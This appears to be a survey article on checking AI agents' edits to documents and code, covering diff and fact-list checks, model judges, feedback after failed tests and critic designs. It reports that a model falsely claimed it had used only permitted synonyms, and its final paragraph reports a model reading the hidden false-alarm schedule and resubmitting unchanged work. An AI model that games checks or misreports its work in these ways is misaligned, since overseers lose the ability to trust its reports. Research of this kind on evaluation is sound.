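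This comparison detects every change in the 35 protected pages, even to a single digit or comma, whereas tests of a program only sample its behaviour. The owner then has to read only the other five pages.

A check that text outside section 5 is unchanged can't detect errors in section 5, or text elsewhere that should have changed. If the owner had asked for a corrected total in section 5, the summary on page 2 would need the new total too. The check would pass if the model forgot the summary and fail if the model updated it. The caption changes in *LEDGER*, which also affect other paragraphs, would cause the same false alarm. The owner can add the summary to the permitted region, but should do so before seeing the edit. Otherwise, the owner may expand the region to fit whatever the model changed.

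A Word file is a ZIP archive of XML files, and saving it can change many bytes without changing anything a reader would notice. A script can extract the paragraphs, table cells and formatting and compare those instead of the bytes. *WordInferBench* includes a check like this for everything the agent was not asked to edit. When Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had to infer the right formatting from the document, it passed this check in 89.6% of tasks. Common failures across the benchmark included changing text and letting formatting spread to unrelated objects.

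Such a comparison detects changes only in what the script extracts, so for a spreadsheet the script has to extract the formulas as well as the displayed values. The comparison can also reject harmless changes. In Wu and Wu's test, the person running one of the agents blamed five failed Word tasks on renumbered internal style labels, though the records don't confirm this.

The identity check doesn't work if the owner asks the model to move the findings to the front and merge two sections, because no region stays in place. The script can then require each old paragraph to appear somewhere in the new file, but it won't detect a paragraph under the wrong heading. If the owner asks the model to shorten the whole report, hardly any paragraph will stay the same word for word, and the owner has to rely on weaker checks.

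### Whether the file still opens

The script should next confirm that it can parse the file, since the later checks depend on this. For Markdown, passing this check proves very little because almost any text is valid.

Checking that an edited file still opens matters more for Word. *WordInferBench* describes agents that unzipped a document, edited the XML and zipped it up again. Their software could rename a label in one place but leave references to the old name elsewhere. Word may then refuse to open the file, or open it and discard the edit without warning. A script that opens the file in Word and reads the edited section back would detect both problems. The script could raise a false alarm if it uses a stricter reader than the one people use.

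A file can open correctly and still contain wrong facts. *PatchWrite* therefore keeps an edit to a manuscript only if the manuscript still compiles and its numbers match recorded evidence. Otherwise, it restores the last good version. Logs from its use in a real product contain both broken markup and numbers with no supporting evidence.

### Numbers, names, dates and quotations

Inside section 5 the wording should change but the facts should not. The script can list the facts it recognises in each version and compare the lists:

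```
for kind in numbers, names, dates, quotations:
    lost  = items(kind, old) - items(kind, new)
    added = items(kind, new) - items(kind, old)
    report everything in lost or added that the owner
        has not approved
```

The lists have to keep repeats. Suppose 12,400 appears in the table and again in a sentence, and the model changes the one in the sentence to 11,850, which already appears elsewhere in the section. The section still contains both figures, so only a list with repeats shows that one 12,400 is gone.

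*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes a working checker of this kind for scientific papers. It compares numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables, and treats "Fig. 1" and "Figure 1" as the same reference. If an edit will delete paragraphs, the checker must be given a list of them in advance, and only the items in those paragraphs may disappear.

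This check detects miscopied figures, altered quotations and invented numbers. It misses errors that leave the numbers and quotations intact but change how they are used. "Costs rose from 11,850 to 13,200" contains the same numbers as "costs fell from 13,200 to 11,850", and a quotation can be copied exactly but attributed to the wrong speaker.

False alarms are common. A check for exact wording can fail when the model writes "6%" as "six per cent" or replaces the second "Ms Okafor" with "she". Wu and Wu found that one of their checks had rejected a set of slide notes for lacking a particular phrase, even though the notes correctly excluded four cancelled flights.

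### Totals, cross-references and counts

The script can also check whether the parts of the report agree with one another:

```
for each table in new that has a total:
    require sum of rows = total, within rounding
for each cross-reference found in both files:
    require same caption at its target in old and new
require same number of sections, tables and rows in old and new
```

If the model swaps two digits in one quarter's costs, the rows no longer add up to the total of 50,350. But the rows and the total both come from the new file, so the check misses errors that leave them consistent. For example, if the model drops the second quarter and recalculates the total as 38,500, the table still adds up. Wu and Wu make the same point about figures in linked files, which can all agree and still be wrong.

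Rounded figures can cause false alarms, as can sums that were already wrong in the old report. The script can run on the old report first and ignore any table that fails there.

A script needs to check that each cross-reference still leads to the right target, not just that the target exists. If a program numbers the tables automatically and the model adds one to section 5, "Table 8" on page 30 may now lead to a different table. Comparing captions before and after the edit detects this, but also flags reworded captions.

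Counting a document's parts is the easiest check to write and the weakest. It detects a missing table or a file that stops halfway, but it also raises a false alarm when the user asked to merge two tables. It doesn't detect altered content, which Laban and colleagues found makes up more of the damage from stronger models. The table below shows which checks detect four errors, all of which leave a file that opens normally.

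| Error | Outside text | Lists of facts | Totals | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits swapped in a table in section 3 | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| One quarter dropped in section 5, total recalculated | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Two quarters' costs exchanged in section 5 | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| "May rise" changed to "will rise" in section 5 | missed | missed | missed | missed |

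The script could catch the swapped costs only if it stored each figure with its labels, as in "second quarter: 11,850". Catching the change from "may" to "will" requires checking the meaning.

### Who decides what may change

The script can take most of its expected values from the old report, including the text outside the section being edited, the lists of facts, the captions and the counts. The owner has to supply the rest, because only the owner knows which section may change, which facts the model may leave out and, if the request corrects a figure, the correct figure. If the old report contains a mistake, such as a supplier's misspelled name, the script will treat it as correct.

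A model that writes the script to check its own edit may misread the request the same way in both, as it may with code and tests. Suppose a user asks for changes to "the transport section", and section 7 also covers transport policy. If the model treats the request as covering both sections, it will rewrite both and its script will permit changes in both, so every check will pass despite the unwanted edit to section 7.

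A bug can also make the permitted region wrong. If the script searches for "5. Transport costs" without the # signs, it finds the entry in the table of contents on page 1. The permitted region then runs from page 1 to page 22, so the identity check covers only 18 pages instead of 35. Worse, a script that works out the permitted region from the differences between the two files will pass any edit.

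The owner can guard against this by having the script print the region's size and its first and last lines before the edit. Mutation testing also works. If the owner changes single characters at random places in a copy of the old report, the identity check should catch about 88% of the changes when the region is right, but only 45% when the table-of-contents bug is present.

Wu and Wu tested the checker for their 50 easy tasks in a similar way, by adding an unrelated change to each correct answer. The checker rejected all 50. Wu and Wu also warn that their reference answers and checks may share assumptions, which a test like this can't reveal.

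### Reading formatting back after each change

*What to Format and How* (Rao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DocFormFlow, a system that checks formatting changes in Word as it makes them. Given a request such as "make every section title bold", a model lists the parts of the document that the request covers, then changes them through Word's programming interface. After each change, the system reads back the new formatting and the model compares it with the instruction. If something is wrong, the model tries again, with a limit of three rounds.

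On 500 tasks, DocFormFlow made 66% to 80% of the required formatting changes correctly, depending on which of seven models it used. None of the four other tools tested got above 26%. On average, 1.2% to 3.4% of the changes DocFormFlow made were wrong or outside the request.

The read-back contributed little to this result. In a separate test, adding it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for three of the four models and raised it by 2.7 points for the fourth. Most of the benefit came from repeating commands that had failed. When no command had failed but a model judged its own work inadequate, further attempts hardly helped, and they lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.9 points. Rao and colleagues found that models often flagged correct formatting as faulty. An ordinary program could avoid this error for simple properties, since it can compare a font size with 12 directly.

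The read-back also relies on the model's own list of targets. If the model mistakes a caption for a section title, the system confirms that the caption is now bold. Rao and colleagues conclude that finding the right targets matters most for accuracy, and the read-back doesn't check that step.

Screenshots are a poor substitute for reading the formatting from the file. In *WordInferBench*, GPT-5.5 looked at screenshots of 280 document pairs and tried to pick the changed properties from a list of 81. It found 35% of the changes, and 74% of the properties it picked had changed.

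### When the wording should change but the meaning should not

A script has very little to compare when it checks a copy-edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reverses the student's reason, which now contradicts the conclusion that America is not ready, still present in the edited essay.

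That sentence would pass all the checks above if it were in section 5. It contains no numbers or quotations, and its only name, "America", is still there. Counting the word "not" wouldn't help either, because it appears twice in each version. Checking for a list of hedging words would show that "perhaps" had disappeared, but it would also flag many harmless edits.

The study doesn't report how often a model reversed an argument. It measures changes in meaning mainly with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. Embeddings also respond to style. In many of the tests, the models also received an expert's comments on the essay, which may have prompted some of the changes in content. The changes in style are easier to interpret. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns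 by 31% to 56%.

### How well model judges notice a change in meaning

A second model can read both versions, but it may miss the change too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven mostly small models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Each model judged the original claim and an edited version separately. Some edits made the claim broader or more certain, as human readers had confirmed, and the models changed their verdict for only 32% of these. They changed it for 5.5% of edits to only the style, format or order.

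The models detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, reacting to 56% of all edits that changed the meaning, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%.

Suppose section 5 has 100 reworded sentences, and the rewording changed the meaning of two. At these average rates, a judge would flag, on average, about five of the 98 sentences that kept their meaning and 0.6 of the two that didn't. A stronger model that sees both versions together should do better.

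Comparing the two versions can still miss errors. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in edited texts that two judges had already accepted. The judges still accepted 52% to 88% of the texts with a changed minor fact, partly because their instructions tolerated small changes. They accepted at most 18% of the texts in which an opinion had become clearly stronger or weaker. One judge alone would have accepted 58% to 68% of those, so most of the rejections came from the other.

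Judges have even more trouble with missing content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

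Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete notes. It still failed when a fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere in the note, and about a third of the facts in the original notes appeared more than once.

An ordinary program that lists the differences between two files finds every passage that somebody has simply deleted, without a model. *AbsenceBench* (2025) showed models an original document next to a shortened copy, and the models did poorly at naming what was missing.

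For section 5, the owner could have a model list the claims in the old text, such as "costs may rise next year", and correct the list by hand. A judge could then check whether the new section makes each claim with the same certainty. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* also recommends that people read a sample of the edits. But if two sentences in 100 have changed in meaning, a random sample of 20 has only a 36% chance of including at least one of them. Since the section is only five pages long, the owner would do better to compare all of it with the old one.

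## What happens when an agent is told that a check failed?

A failed check helps only if the agent is told about it and can find the mistake. Agents rarely find their mistakes on their own. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

Cuadron and Gupta used BOBA's hidden tests to find out how little feedback an agent needs from an outside check. When an agent submitted work that failed, it received a message that external verification had failed, with no explanation of what was wrong. The message told it to fix the project and resubmit without changing or creating test files. The agent had one attempt at a repair before the next request.

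### One message in the same conversation

The first version of the experiment ran the whole chain in a single conversation, so the agent's input still included its earlier work. The table shows how often five models repaired a request they had missed, and how often they then failed the next request.

| Model | Misses repaired | Next request failed after a repair | Next request failed without a repair | Next request failed after work that passed first time |
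|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6% | 5.7% | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 8.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 12.4% | 30.0% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.4% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

Models handled the next request about as well on repaired code as on code that had passed the first time. Three models did slightly better on repaired code, probably because the mistakes they could repair came from easier projects. This difference in difficulty must also explain part of the gap between repaired and unrepaired code.

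The benefit came from being told about the failure, not from a fresh look at the code. When the researchers moved three of the models to a new conversation without mentioning the failure, the next request failed about as often as before or slightly more often.

When agents were told after every failed submission that a check had failed, the share of chains in which all 20 requests passed rose by 8 to 16 percentage points. It rose from 65.7% to 77.5% for Claude Fable 5 and from 43.9% to 59.3% for GPT-5.6.

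### The same message in a new conversation

In BOBA's main setting, each request starts a new conversation, so the agent has no record of writing the faulty code. In this test, the agent received the old request again with a message that the check had failed, and it tried to repair the project before moving on. The table shows first-attempt results for six of the ten models, without and with the message.

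| Model | Chains working at the end | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% → 68.6% | 31.8% → 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% → 69.6% | 27.5% → 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% → 73.9% | 21.1% → 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% → 44.6% | 41.1% → 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% → 53.9% | 35.0% → 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.7% → 46.8% | 43.2% → 47.9% |

The share of chains working at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average across the ten models, with individual models gaining 1 to 22 points. The gains for the three OpenAI models were small enough to be due to chance.

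The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression at some stage by 3 to 9 points, because an agent that has to work out again how the code fits together can fix one thing and break another. But more chains worked at the end, so the repairs were worth making on balance.

### Why the name of a test is worth several rejections

An agent that submits faulty work has usually tested it and concluded that it is correct. An agent given a bare rejection learns that this conclusion is wrong, but it must then search the same code with the same understanding of the request. The name of a failing test narrows the search. In the cleo project, GPT-5.6 broke tests named `test_argument_decorator` and `test_option_decorator`, and those names identify the two functions it had rewritten.

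Cuadron and Gupta compared the two kinds of message with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, in the setting with one conversation per chain.

| Message | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection, once | 30% | 30% |
| Failing tests named, once | 46% | 47% |
| Bare rejection, up to three times | 44% | 48% |
| Bare rejection, up to eight times | 54% | 59% |

Naming the tests once therefore did about as much as three bare rejections. GPT-5.6's second round repaired only about 12% of the remaining mistakes, and later rounds mostly repaired less. If every round had repaired 30% of what was left, eight rounds would have repaired 94% of the original mistakes. The mistakes that remain probably come from the agent misreading the request, which repeating the rejection doesn't correct. GPT-5.6 typically used 78 model calls on a mistake it never repaired, compared with about 17 on one it did.

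Telling the agent which tests had failed helped even more when it started a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of the failing projects when it was given the test names, compared with 16.8% when it was told once that the check had failed, without names, and 28.8% when it was told this four times. But 12% of its repairs with test names broke something that had worked, compared with 7% of its repairs after a single message without names, because the agent changed more code when it had the names.

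*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) also found that precise feedback helps. When agents were repairing violations of a project's design rules, giving them the locations found by a commercial checker raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points.

A script that compares a file with its old version can be equally specific. For the ledger, it could report that the amount in row 212 has changed from 1,486.20 to 1,468.20, so the agent would not have to search for the error.

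### What false alarms cost

Real checks sometimes reject correct work. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta ran GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains and sent the same message after every faulty submission and a random share of correct ones. The table shows the share of chains completed, again with one conversation per chain.

| Messages sent | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
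| After faulty work only | 60% | 64% |
| Also after one in ten correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| Also after one in two correct submissions | 47% | 53% |

At a false-alarm rate of one in ten, GPT-5.6 received 147 false alarms and 58 true ones, yet it completed only two fewer chains. It nearly always changed something in response, but about 98% of these changes left the work passing.

At a false-alarm rate of one in two, GPT-5.6 received an average of seven false alarms per chain. Each had a 1.4% chance of making it break correct work, and such breakage ended about one chain in ten. Responding to false alarms also took up 34% of its model calls, compared with 10% at the lower rate. With only 100 chains, a difference of a few points in the table could be due to chance.

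False alarms are more dangerous when the agent can't remember its work. In new conversations, 3.5% to 11.4% of false alarms led an agent to break a passing test. When Claude Opus 5.5 received false alarms after half of its correct submissions, 67% of its chains worked at the end, compared with 76% when every alarm was true and 69% with no messages. With false alarms, 44% of its chains had a regression, compared with 20% with no messages.

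### Can another model give the verdict?

The message in these experiments was reliable because it came from tests that the projects' developers had written. Without such tests, another model could read the new code and accept or reject it.

Cuadron and Gupta tried this with ten models. For each model, they collected 109 faulty implementations from its earlier runs and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. A reviewer could write and run tests, and could accept the code, reject it or decline to decide. The table shows the results for four of the reviewers.

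| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Strictness didn't help, because GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as faulty code. Nearly all the reviewers ran their own tests, but their verdicts were no better when they did.

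Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten. At the rates in the table, if it reviewed 1,000 submissions of which 86 were faulty, the average rate in BOBA, it would reject about 20 of the faulty ones and 71 of the correct ones. These false alarms would do little harm in a continuing conversation, but the reviewer would miss more than three quarters of the mistakes. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the experiment used only requests that the author had got wrong at least once, which are probably harder to judge than most.

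The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of the faulty code they had written themselves, but only 37% to 52% of other models' faulty code. They probably misread the request the same way when reviewing as when writing, as models do when they test their own code.

### Telling the agent which tests to run

Many projects already have tests that would expose a regression, but an agent may not know which ones its edit affects, and running all of them can take too long. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave agents a map from each source file to the tests that depend on it. To build the map, the tool reads a Python project, records which functions call or import one another, matches tests to code by name and location, and saves the result as a plain text file. The agent also gets a 20-line instruction to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures before it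 submits.

The experiment ran a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. One group of runs had ordinary instructions, a second was also told to write tests first, and a third got those test-first instructions and the map.

| | Ordinary instructions | Test first | Test first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
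| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 (6.1%) | 799 (9.9%) | 155 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30% | 33% | 33% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that the map cut regressions by 70%, and that telling a small model to test first does harm unless the model is also told which tests matter. But the share of patches that broke something didn't fall. The bad patches broke fewer tests with the map, and that difference depends on very few patches.

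The first and third columns differ by 407 broken tests, and two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy account for 390 of them. In one, the agent with ordinary instructions broke all 322 existing tests and the agent with the map broke 12. In the other, the agent with ordinary instructions broke all 80 and the agent with the map submitted nothing. Without these two tasks, the totals are 160 and 143. The harm from the test-first instructions is just as concentrated, since three patches broke 603 tests between them.

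A second trial used a different small model on 25 tasks. The model solved eight with the map and six without it, and caused no regressions either way. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests. The idea is still sensible, because the map adds very little overhead and points the agent to expected results that predate its edit. Stronger models with more room for input may need the map less. The map can't help with behaviour that no existing test covers.

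### Prompts that ask an agent to verify

The cheapest option is to tell the agent to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 verification designs using seven models, on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. Without any of the designs, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how each design changed the share of tasks solved, in percentage points averaged over the models, and its cost as a multiple of the usual cost.

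| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
| Request to recheck before finishing | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13–1.20 for one version |
| Automatic rejection | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

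Reminders often prompted the agents to run something, but not always the right check. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to fix lines that ran past the margin of a LaTeX document by replacing words, using only synonyms from a supplied list. After a reminder to run what it had changed and read the output, Kimi-K2.7-Code compiled the document and found no overlong lines. It also looked at part of the diff, then reported that it had used only allowed synonyms. The grader rejected the document because some replacements weren't on the list.

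In a run without reminders, the same model wrote a script that compared every replacement with the list, and it passed. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show that reminders usually hurt. But compiling the document tests only whether the requested change worked. The reminder didn't include the limit on permitted edits, which is a preservation requirement.

Checking can itself cause a failure. In another task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that published two versions of a website. After receiving a message to recheck its work, it published test content to both versions and left it there, so the finished server failed.

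The automatic rejection in the table was a message to the agent that a verification pass had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. It still raised the scores. The models initially got 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks wrong, so the message was often true by chance. In BOBA, where agents got 8.6% of submissions wrong, the same message would usually be false.

The separate critic was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started in a new conversation, ran the finished work and returned a list of problems. In two of the four versions, it also read a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in lines that also contained an internet address. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, found that the pattern missed it, and sent back the example. The agent then corrected the pattern and passed.

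These gains seem to conflict with the poor performance of BOBA's reviewers. One difference is that the critic's feedback included concrete failures, which the agent could reproduce and fix, whereas BOBA's reviewers could return only a verdict. The critic also had more mistakes to find. Some of its benefit may come just from giving the agent another round of work, since the best version of automatic rejection scored within 3.5 points of the best critic on Terminal-Bench and within 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The critic cost much less than automatic rejection, though. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often its verdicts were right.

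### Who supplies the check, and what it costs

Running a good check costs very little. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that each run of BOBA's hidden tests uses about a tenth of a cent of computing, compared with average model fees of $9 to $22 for a whole chain. Repairs cost more than checks, and those made in new conversations raised the typical number of model calls per chain by 8% to 35%.

The estimate leaves out the work of writing the tests, which takes the most effort. In BOBA the developers had already written them, and the map in TDAD also relies on tests that earlier programmers wrote. When no such tests exist, the person who made the request can still try the new feature before asking for the next one, and say what went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta recommend this because a mistake is easier to fix before anything depends on it.

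A critic needs only the request and the finished work, so it is the easiest check to add. Using four critics instead of one raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.8% and increased the total cost by a third. But a critic may misread the request in the same way the agent did.

Good feedback can also make a cheaper model sufficient. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, a mid-sized model with the outside checker made twice as many successful repairs as the largest model working alone, at about a fifth of the cost per run. That design needed a second check for deletions, since an agent can remove a violation by deleting the code that contains it.

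Whoever supplies the check has to keep it out of the agent's control. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes the tests and another repairs the code, and the tests stay fixed so the second agent can't change them to suit its patch. In their false-alarm experiment, Cuadron and Gupta first stored the schedule of false alarms in files the agents could read, and GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of chains. In that run, it responded to 11% of the false alarms by resubmitting its work unchanged. When the researchers moved the files out of reach and repeated the experiment, that rate fell to 1.4%.
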